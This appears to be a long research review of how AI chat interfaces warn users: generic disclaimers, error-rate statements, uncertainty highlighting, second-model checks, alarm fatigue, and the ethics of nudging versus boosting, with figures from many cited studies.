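ChatGPT and Gemini show a short warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of the chat window (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*). The warning appears whether the answer is right or wrong, much as the "external" tag appears on all outside email, so people can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. It can only make them more careful in general. That improves their judgement if they check answers, but not if they just trust every answer less.

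*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a more explicit notice with two other designs. The researchers gave 400 online participants two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photos of jars, and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans the jars held. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made bad advice as common as good advice.

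One group got the advice by itself. A second got it with a fixed reminder to verify it, because the AI might lack the full context. A third got it with the model's low-confidence words in red, and a fourth got reasons for an answer without the answer itself. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives d′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong.

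| What came with the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Fixed reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Only the reminder led people to accept more correct advice and less wrong advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that a simple notice can work better than more specialised methods, but the evidence is limited. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 decisions or fewer, and the reminder's advantage on their combined measure, with a p-value of .04, was one of 36 such comparisons in the table.

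The improvement also didn't extend to the jars. People with the reminder moved more than halfway towards helpful estimates 74 percent of the time and towards unhelpful ones 53 percent of the time, compared with 80 and 61 percent for people without it. Both groups had a d′ of just under 0.6, so the reminder seems to have made people give all the advice a little less weight.

Bo and colleagues suspect that a fixed notice loses its effect as people get used to it, but four questions are too few to tell. They suggest that such a notice may suit new users, or a tutoring chatbot that students open only occasionally. Everyone in the experiment also answered before seeing the AI's advice, which may itself reduce overreliance.

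Making the notice more prominent may not help much. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people read short texts about finance, health and AI with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. On a five-point scale, they rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.2 for the small one, 3.4 for the bold one and 3.3 for the banner. But they also rated it at 3.1 when there was no disclaimer, so these ratings are a poor measure of influence.

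Telling people more about the risks does change their attitudes. Zhou and colleagues showed 500 American adults five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual disclaimer at the bottom. The other four groups first read cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who hadn't (p < .001). Trust was lower still when the risks on the cards were specific to health (p = .021). Explaining why language models make such mistakes had no clear additional effect (p = .071).

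Although the cards lowered trust, we can't tell whether they improved people's judgement, because the experiment didn't measure whether anyone accepted or rejected an answer. People who read the cards were no more confident about when to use AI than people who didn't (3.85 compared with 3.97, a difference that could be chance). No group saw the chatbot without any warning, so we can't tell what the usual warning line does by itself. People also rated how important each risk was shortly before they rated their trust, which may have hinted at what the researchers expected.

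The cards reduced people's preference for AI over ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition, but had no detectable effect on that preference for companionship or healthy living. This is an improvement only if web search gives better answers to medical questions, which the experiment didn't test.

One weakness of the usual warning is that it mentions a risk without explaining what to do about it. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers that found frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond. The reminder in the LSAT experiment told people to verify the advice, which might be why it worked comparatively well.

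### Stating how often the AI is wrong

A warning can give the error rate of the particular system people are using, or it can be more general. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested both kinds in three preregistered experiments. People played doctors who had to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. Some had to call a sample positive if it had more dark cells than light, and others had the opposite rule.

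For the first 60 samples, an AI's recommendation appeared above the image. The AI misclassified all ten samples with one particular mix of cells, such as 40 percent dark and 60 percent light, and classified the other 50 correctly. People then learned that the AI had been switched off and classified 25 more samples alone. If they kept misjudging that mix, they had probably picked up the AI's bias.

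In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third got no figure. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples that the AI got wrong.

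| Experiment and warning | AI on, warned | AI on, not warned | AI off, warned | AI off, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 29% | 13% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the AI's risk of error than its accuracy. The averages lean that way, but the group told "20% wrong" and the group told "80% correct" didn't differ significantly. In the second half of the AI-assisted samples, the only part where any of the groups differed significantly, the p-value for this comparison was .997. Vicente and Matute base their conclusion on the "20% wrong" group differing significantly from people who got no figure, while the "80% correct" group didn't, but this doesn't show that the two groups differed from each other.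 Rieger and colleagues made the same mistake with labels on search results.

Earlier findings on this kind of framing are mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Lacson and colleagues in which the framing changed how people used a diagnostic aid. They also cite Kim and Song, who found that giving people any performance figure made them less likely to accept an AI's suggestions, however it was framed.

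Not knowing the error rate doesn't seem to have been the main reason students followed wrong recommendations. Students who had received no figure followed them most often, yet afterwards they estimated that 22 percent of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17 percent. The estimates were further off in the "20% wrong" group (27 percent) and the "80% correct" group (35 percent).

#### Did the bias outlast the AI?

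The third experiment included a group that never had the AI's help. In the final part, when everyone worked alone, this group misjudged 6 percent of the critical samples. People who had used the AI without a warning misjudged 24 percent, and those who had used it with a warning misjudged 15 percent. The AI's bias had therefore carried over into decisions made without it.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this carry-over, because the warned group didn't differ significantly from people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly either. Combining the two experiments that used the general warning gives much stronger evidence. A rough calculation from their averages gives a reduction of about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

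The warning had a less consistent effect while the AI was on. It reduced errors by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment and by only 3 in the third. People in the third experiment who were warned still misjudged 32 percent of the critical samples, compared with 4 percent for people without the AI. In the first two experiments, the warnings also did not detectably change whether people extended the AI's bias to ambiguous samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

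The warnings didn't noticeably increase errors where the AI was right, which suggests that people became better at judging the advice. But they could classify nearly all the samples correctly by eye, so they had little reason to reject correct advice even if they distrusted the system. On questions that people can't judge for themselves, a warning might lead them to discount right and wrong answers alike.

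None of the participants were recruited as doctors. But the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that medical training doesn't guarantee that people will resist wrong advice. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. So the carry-over may extend beyond invented diseases, although a single case study can't show how common it is.

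### Signalling doubt about a particular answer

A chatbot can single out an answer by sounding unsure about it. The choice of words can have a very large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
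| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But people seem to have treated the neutral "I would answer it's" much like "I'm fairly sure it's". If so, people can assume a chatbot is confident even when it doesn't say so.

It also matters whether the AI expresses the doubt as its own. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a finding that a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

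Such wording helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 70 percent of the time when it expresses 70 percent confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident even when wrong. If the figures in the table carried over to real use, stating a wrong answer with certainty would raise acceptance of it from 68 to 96 percent, and nearly everyone would reject a right answer worded hesitantly.

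#### Showing where the doubt lies

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed signals of uncertainty help. They had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with yes or no. Everyone saw an AI's answer to each question and could follow its links or search the web. Four of the eight AI answers were right. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step, and a fourth saw words shaded in red, with darker shades marking higher uncertainty.

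| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Answered correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the signals significantly improved accuracy. Shading the words raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, though the overall increase, from 67 to 73 percent, only just reached significance. The scores for each step made no detectable difference to agreement, but people who saw them checked less. They clicked a link for 32 percent of the questions and searched the web for 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent when people saw no uncertainty signal.

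Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer instead of looking at other sources. The scores are a poor substitute for those sources if the model producing them is overconfident. Checking less did no visible harm in the experiment, but the researchers had chosen questions that are hard to answer with an ordinary search. It could do more harm where a quick search would have revealed the error.

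Word-level highlighting also doesn't directly measure whether a claim is true. A language model writes text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each one. In the LSAT experiment, Bo and colleagues highlighted a piece in strong red if its probability was below about 37 percent (a natural log probability below −1). A low probability may mean that the model is unsure of a fact, or only that it could have phrased the same thing in several ways. A model can also state a common misconception without using any improbable words.

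This may be why highlighting did little to improve people's judgement on the LSAT questions, where they accepted less of both correct and incorrect advice. Highlighting also made them rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. With highlighting, people gained more confidence when they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly (p = .03).

Colour worked better when it marked a fact that people could easily look up. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary search with an AI-based search tool, which let people finish faster but sometimes gave them wrong information. An earlier version, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), describes a typical error, in which the tool reported a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it had mixed up the measurements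 with the seats up and the seats down. People rarely asked a follow-up question when they saw the figure alone, but did so more often when a colour marked it as uncertain.

The colours helped people spot wrong information substantially more often and make more accurate decisions, according to *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They also made the search slightly less pleasant. The average rating fell from 4.2 without colours to 3.9 when they marked only low confidence, and to 3.7 when they marked both high and low confidence.

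The conditions were favourable, because the colour marked the figure that was wrong and people could check it by asking again. People couldn't check answers to the medical and LSAT questions as easily. A mark probably helps most when it prompts a quick check that lets people find out whether the answer is right. People who can't check have to decide how much to trust the mark.

### When an unmarked answer looks safe

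Marking some answers as doubtful can also make the others look more reliable than they are. Kaiser and colleagues describe this implied truth effect for news headlines, and it could occur with AI answers even if the marks are informative.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and marks ten as doubtful. Five of those ten are wrong, so a marked answer is much more likely than average to be wrong. But 15 of the 90 unmarked answers are also wrong, or one in six, which is only slightly better than the one in five for all the answers together. A user who checks 30 answers at random catches six errors on average. If she instead checks only the ten marked answers, she catches five with a third of the work. That may be worthwhile, but she would be mistaken to treat the unmarked answers as safe.

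The same thing may have happened within single answers in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. If a few words are red, the rest of the text may look approved. This would explain why the shading increased agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. A notice under every answer avoids this problem because it applies to all of the text.

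Warnings might also make an AI seem more honest. One of Todkar's respondents felt that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and so trusted the information more. But a disclaimer that appears on every answer is no evidence that the model can detect its own mistakes. The same reaction would be sensible with a person, since someone who admits to being unsure is often more reliable when they do sound sure.

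There is little evidence that many people react this way. Todkar's argument rests on written comments from a small sample, and people trusted the texts about AI no more than those about finance. In the much larger experiment by Zhou and colleagues, detailed warnings reduced people's belief in the competence, honesty and goodwill of AI systems.

A warning can also lower trust in a system that is trustworthy. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. The warning could outweigh what people saw of the model's performance.

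## When should an AI system warn or slow its user?

A system that warns people only about answers that are probably wrong needs evidence of which answers those are. The evidence has to be at least partly independent of the advice, because a check that repeats the reasoning behind a wrong answer will usually reach the same answer. A phishing filter can compare the link in an email with the supposed sender. A search engine that warns about confirmation bias needs data on the user's view and the viewpoint of each result. An AI adviser often has no comparable evidence, so designers have either the model itself or a second model check the answer.

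### How independent is the check?

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models check their own answers to questions about medical images. Six openly available models each answered the questions and then, in a fresh session, judged whether their answers were right. On average, they approved 71 percent of their wrong answers. Although nothing in the prompt revealed where an answer came from, the odds of a model approving a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, depending on the model, if it had produced the answer itself than if another model had.

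Asking the model to solve the problem again without seeing its first answer didn't help much, because 79 percent of the time the new answer repeated the original mistake or was consistent with it. A narrower check did somewhat better. The model picked a visible feature that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, such as which lung a shadow is in, and then looked for that feature in a session that included neither answer. This overturned 24 percent of the wrong answers that the model had approved and 12 percent of the right ones. Almost three quarters of the overturned answers were wrong, but more than half of all the answers in this test were wrong. If only 10 percent had been wrong, about 18 percent of the overturned answers would have been wrong.

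A second model is more independent, but not completely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error.

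Suppose a system warns users whenever a second model disagrees with the first. If the second model also fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those shared failures, they will agree on 30 percent of the first model's errors. The system will flag the other 70 percent. It will also flag a right answer whenever the second model gets that question wrong, which might happen 10 percent of the time.

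### Why warnings lose credibility as the AI improves

Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, a later version gets only 20 wrong, and the detector stays the same.

| | 100 wrong answers in 1,000 | 20 wrong answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (70%) | 70 | 14 |
| Right answers flagged (10%) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 44% | 12.5% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 3.6% | 0.7% |

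With the better AI, seven out of eight warnings are false. The detector is as good as before, but it has fewer errors to find and more right answers to flag by mistake. To keep 44 percent of the warnings correct, the detector's designers would have to cut the share of right answers it flags from 10 percent to less than 2 percent.

The detector may also find fewer of the errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's work. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong maths solutions from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one. At 17 percent, a detector would flag only three or four of the 20 wrong answers in the example. The strong models' wrong solutions were more coherent, while the weak models often contradicted themselves. The checkers also approved slightly more of the strong models' right solutions,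 so false alarms might fall too. These models are far behind today's, and more capable checkers did better on questions of medium difficulty, but little better on the hardest ones.

A less accurate AI with a better warning signal can therefore leave its users with more correct answers. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and flags all of its errors and nothing else, users who can solve 80 percent of the flagged questions themselves end up with 98 percent right. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time and never flags anything, users who accept every answer get 95 percent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) sets out when the less accurate AI should lead to better results, and reports an experiment with visual judgements in which it did.

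### When an interruption is worth its cost

A simple rule is to interrupt the user when

p × H × c > K

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, H is the harm if the user acts on a wrong answer, c is the chance that the interruption leads the user to catch the error, and K is the downside of interrupting.

Suppose someone asks the less accurate AI a low-stakes question, such as what year a film came out, and the detector flags the answer. The answer has a 44 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong year does 10 pence worth of harm and a warning would lead the user to catch half of the errors, the warning prevents an average of 0.44 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.2 pence of harm. But it takes ten seconds, which cost 5 pence to someone who values their time at £18 an hour, so the warning isn't worth it.

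As a high-stakes example, suppose a hospital pharmacist asks the more accurate AI for a dose and the detector flags the answer. The chance of an error is only 12.5 percent. But if a wrong dose does £10,000 of harm on average and the pharmacist would catch half of the errors by checking, the interruption is worth £625 in prevented harm, while a two-minute check costs perhaps £2.

By this rule, the pharmacist should check the unflagged doses too. Only 0.7 percent of them are wrong, but checking one is still worth about £34. However, the rule leaves out the harm done when an interruption makes someone reject a right answer. Suppose the pharmacist wrongly changes 5 percent of the right doses when interrupted, and each change also does £10,000 of harm. This adds an expected cost of about £440 for a flagged dose, which is less than the £625 benefit, but almost £500 for an unflagged dose, where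 the benefit is only £34. Interrupting every time would then do far more harm than good, however high the stakes.

### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

A false alarm can also make people less likely to respond to the next one, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Designers of safety systems usually accept this risk. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes their "fail-safe approach", in which they set the threshold so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm, because missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm.

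Hospitals have a lot of experience with the effects of frequent alarms. In adult intensive care, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and over 80 percent require no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Of the 48 studies of alerts found by a review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 mainly positive ones. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched them off. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that nurses caring for seriously ill children did the same or changed the thresholds. An alarm that requires no action isn't always false, but users would probably respond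 similarly to an AI whose warnings are correct 12.5 percent of the time.

Experimental results are less consistent on how much the false-alarm rate affects people's responses to warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people looking for hazards in road scenes ignored the warning sounds whether or not the system was fairly reliable. The paper cites some driving-simulator studies in which people complied less when there were more false alarms, and others in which the rate made little difference. In one of these studies, false alarms had an advantage, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

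Any imperfect detector may also lead users to assume that unflagged answers are safe. *HALT* (2026), which presents a detector of invented content in AI answers, recommends that people in safety-critical settings also review unflagged answers.

People also underuse good detectors. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60, 85 or 96 percent reliable. The 85 and 96 percent aids improved people's judgement, but earlier studies had found that people with such aids did much worse than they could have. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from similar research that people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but the increase is smaller than it should be.

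Reliability can be a misleading measure of warnings, though. If it means the share of all answers classified correctly, the detector in the example is 88 percent reliable with the weaker AI and 90 percent reliable with the better one, even though the share of its warnings that are correct falls from 44 to 12.5 percent.

### Hiding only the doubtful advice

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) defines selective friction as a design in which the user always sees the AI's prediction, with a yellow flag if the model's uncertainty falls within a set range. Selective prediction instead hides the uncertain predictions. Developers usually estimate its benefits by simulation, assuming that people who don't see a prediction will decide as they would without an AI.

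*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians. They chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw all the scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so wrong scores were detected almost perfectly. They also hid a few correct scores for realism.

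| Where the AI's score was wrong or hidden | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 42 percent of the needed ones. The paper's full title says that selective prediction "increases false negatives" (missed treatments). This is true compared with no AI, but clinicians who saw the wrong scores missed just as many. Jabbour and colleagues also conclude that hiding the scores partly restores accuracy. However, they compared each group only with decisions made without AI, so they haven't shown that 55 percent accuracy is a real improvement on 50. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed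 to the later mistakes.

Clinicians may have missed treatments because they took a hidden score as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. They had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this, but may not have kept that in mind. The rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with hidden scores than without AI among people who had never used a decision-support tool at work, and 2 points higher among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the researchers didn't test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

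### Adapting the friction to the user

Designers can also decide when to intervene based on how much the user trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), Srinivasan and Thomason had people answer science questions and had doctors diagnose invented patients. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent when it was higher.

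The researchers then tried interventions that appeared only when trust was above 8. A ten-second pause after the advice reduced reliance errors and made people more accurate on the science questions. Showing people reasons the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 percent, depending on the task. Showing these reasons with every answer helped less. When the AI was overconfident, showing them every time left people with high trust worse off than no intervention did.

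This is encouraging evidence for using friction sparingly, but the groups were small (20 or 30 people each) and the main comparisons cover only moments when people's trust was very high or very low. The interventions can change how much people trust the AI, so Montgomery and colleagues' warning about selecting on something that happens after treatment also applies here.

Using trust as a trigger also has practical problems. Few people would rate their trust after every answer, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the interaction, their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the real ratings. If the AI is much better than the user, high trust can also be justified, and a pause will mostly delay right answers.

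The user's likely skill would be a more direct trigger, since whether to interrupt depends on whether the user can catch the error, but there is less evidence on this. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) modelled how people predict diabetes with an AI's help and found that explanations seemed to redirect intuitive thinkers' attention more than reflective thinkers'. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) tested a system that estimates when a user needs help. People accepted its help more often when the timing matched their estimated need, though accepting help doesn't mean they benefited from it.

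### When the user can't check the answer

Some questions are so far beyond the user that more time doesn't help. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Their final answers were about 74 percent accurate, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every AI answer immediately. The extra time was also expensive, since they were paid at least $17.50 per question.

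Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to check, written by the same AI. For the questions the AI had answered wrongly, experts thought at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. But the list didn't help. Freelancers who had it scored 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who didn't. Perhaps the freelancers could find relevant pages but couldn't tell which legal exception or surgical detail decided the case.

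Other studies gave people something they could check themselves. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), showing web search results with an AI's answers helped people detect false content, but also made them rate the AI lower. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which breaking a data analysis into steps that people could edit made it easier to verify. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and suggests that software could find and highlight these. Such inconsistencies will probably become rarer, though, because stronger models contradict themselves less often when they are wrong.

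If the user can't check the AI's answer, the interruption has to bring in new information, such as a test or, as Berger and colleagues propose, an opinion from a second person who hasn't seen the answer. Ten more seconds of thought won't help a patient judge whether an AI is right that a mole is harmless, but a biopsy will usually settle it.

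## When does steering users become manipulation, and what does the law say?

A person who can't check an AI's answer usually can't check a warning about that answer either, so whoever designs the warning has some power over the person's decision. The same is true of phishing banners and labels on search results. Critics of nudging have long argued about when this power becomes manipulation.

### Freedom and autonomy

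In a 2010 essay quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made the well-known objection that nudges can reduce people's autonomy while leaving their freedom almost untouched. They take freedom to depend on the options open to a person, and autonomy to be control over one's own evaluation and deliberation. If a nudge pushes people towards an option by some means other than giving reasons, their choice partly reflects the designer's tactics. For example, an employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives her staff a new option. If she enrols them by default because she knows they will never get round to leaving, she is steering them, even if they end up richer.

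Suppose a government could get people to brush their teeth more often by flashing a subliminal message during television programmes. This would take away no options, but Hausman and Welch think it might still threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up has at least made that decision herself, whereas the viewer doesn't know that anyone influenced him.

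Gingerich (2015) points out in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare* that philosophers' unease about nudges is also about the relationship between a government and its citizens. That concern doesn't apply directly to a software company, but the concern about deliberation does.

Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies that people always choose within some arrangement. For example, somebody has to number television channels, and viewers are more likely to pick channel 2 or 3 than channel 150, even when switching takes almost no effort. He also argues that people keep their agency as long as they can easily refuse a nudge. A satellite navigation system suggests a route, but the driver picks the destination and can ignore the directions. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), however, he accepts that people can object to designers with illicit aims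 and to manipulative measures they haven't consented to.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. They are more comfortable with measures that counter a weakness without favouring any option, such as a cooling-off period or a requirement to make an active choice. But they argue that deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another, even if an accidental layout would have influenced the choice just as much.

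Both arguments apply to AI advice. An interface has to show the AI's answer either before or after the user forms a view, and *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) treats both as nudges. Showing the answer first makes people more likely to accept it, through anchoring. Asking people for their own answer first is much like requiring an active choice, because it doesn't favour any particular answer, though people may then stick to the one they gave.

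Most people seem comfortable with most nudges. Sunstein discusses a survey by Hagman and colleagues of 952 people in Sweden and the United States, in which majorities in both countries accepted six of eight nudges. For example, 83 percent of Swedes and 76 percent of Americans approved of a company rearranging its cafeteria to promote healthy food. Fewer than half of Americans (43 and 46 percent) accepted the other two, which made people organ donors or charged air passengers for their carbon emissions unless they objected. Sunstein suspects that people don't want designers to use their inertia or inattention against them. Hausman and Welch object to something similar.

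### When an easy refusal isn't enough

The warnings that Rieger and colleagues put over search results pass Sunstein's test because they gave a reason and let people show the result by clicking a button. Yet people avoided hidden results about as much when the experimenters chose at random which results to hide. In the follow-up, 65 percent of people with randomly hidden results never clicked the button, compared with 48 percent of those for whom the page hid results that agreed with them.

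Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results restricts people's agency, and they warn that someone with other motives could use the same method to steer people away from anything. The warning about misuse is fair, but anyone who skipped a result because they trusted the label was still making their own decision, as a driver does when following a navigation system.

The comparison with a navigation system has two weaknesses, though. The driver chose the destination, while the experimenters chose the goal of reading less from one's own side. A driver who follows bad directions also finds out when she ends up in the wrong place, but someone who skips a hidden article never learns what was in it, so she can't tell that the warning is unreliable. Complaints might not reveal the problem either, since participants rated all versions of the page about equally useful and easy to use.

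An easy way to refuse a nudge therefore protects people only if they can tell when to refuse. That should be easier when a label leaves the search result visible.

### The case for boosts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) argue that boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do. A boost needs the person's cooperation, so its purpose has to be open, and anyone who doesn't share that purpose can decline. An openly announced default respects autonomy less than a boost does, because people may know about the default without understanding how it changes their behaviour.

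They also propose a practical test. A measure was probably a nudge if people return to their old behaviour once it is gone, and more likely a boost if the new behaviour lasts. The same measure can therefore fall into either category. For example, a warning that shows a link's real address is a nudge if people stop checking addresses when it disappears, but has worked as a boost if they keep checking.

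Sunstein argues that some of the best nudges are boosts, because warnings and clear statistics can improve people's judgement. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that such measures help only where someone has put them in place, and no policymaker controls everything people read.

Respect for autonomy doesn't make a measure effective, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff acknowledge. In *Searching for the Whole Truth*, Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2023) argued for boosting intellectual humility, saying it would preserve autonomy and be harder to abuse. But when Bredius tested the idea, it made no detectable difference to how people searched.

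Boosts also take time, and people have to want to learn. Many of the boosts that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe take from a few minutes to a few hours. Herzog and Hertwig (2024) warn in *Boosting* that this may favour people who are already better educated, and add that few studies have tested boosts outside the laboratory or over long periods. Nudges can be unequal too, because opting out takes some attention and motivation, and people with less of either may be more likely to stay with the designer's choice.

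Herzog and Hertwig also worry that companies will use boosts to shift responsibility onto individuals. Credit card companies, for example, have promoted financial education in schools, which critics see as a way to avoid regulation. An AI company could likewise offer lessons in critical thinking instead of fixing an interface that encourages people to accept wrong answers.

One compromise is what Herzog and Hertwig call self-nudging, in which people learn to rearrange their own surroundings. Someone might install an app that delays the opening of distracting apps. Like many nudges, this works by adding friction, but the person has chosen it and knows why it is there. An AI product could offer a similar setting that hides its answer until the user has typed their own.

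### Does disclosing a nudge weaken it?

In most experiments, telling people about a nudge doesn't remove most of its effect, which suggests that nudges don't work only because people fail to notice them. The American Marketing Association's *Managing Defaults* describes a series of experiments in which defaults still worked when the researchers disclosed them, including one that offered people hot chocolate with or without whipped cream by default.

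*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 estimates from 23 publications. According to a summary by the JRC, the European Commission's research service, transparent nudges changed behaviour somewhat more than covert ones. This may be because explaining a nudge also gives people a reason to go along with it. Paunov and colleagues, for example, got more people to commit time to a study by explaining why they had preselected the option to do so.

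Disclosure can still weaken a nudge. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, cites an experiment by Gråd and colleagues in which greater transparency reduced the share of people who followed the nudge from 62 to 50 percent. The significance of this drop depends on how many people would have made the same choice without the nudge. If 40 percent would have, disclosure cut the nudge's effect from 22 percentage points to 10.

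Many of these experiments also involved choices that mattered little to participants. Someone who doesn't care whether she gets whipped cream has no reason to resist the default, even if she knows about it. She might react differently if she learned that a search engine was hiding articles she agreed with.

Designers can probably disclose a useful nudge without making it much less effective. But if people follow a nudge even when they know about it, disclosure does little to protect them from a harmful one. The American Marketing Association raises the same problem for defaults that aren't in consumers' interests.

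### Who chooses the goal?

With phishing, the user, the employer and the email provider all want to keep people from opening fraudulent links. They may disagree about how many genuine links people should miss as a result, but not about which links are bad. A careless click can also harm others, such as the patients whose records a hospital keeps, which strengthens the case for steering.

Opinions have no such standard. Rieger and colleagues describe misinformation as an external threat, whereas confirmation bias is part of a person's own thinking and is sometimes useful. If a search company reduces users' clicks on articles that support their views, it is deciding how much they should read from their own side.

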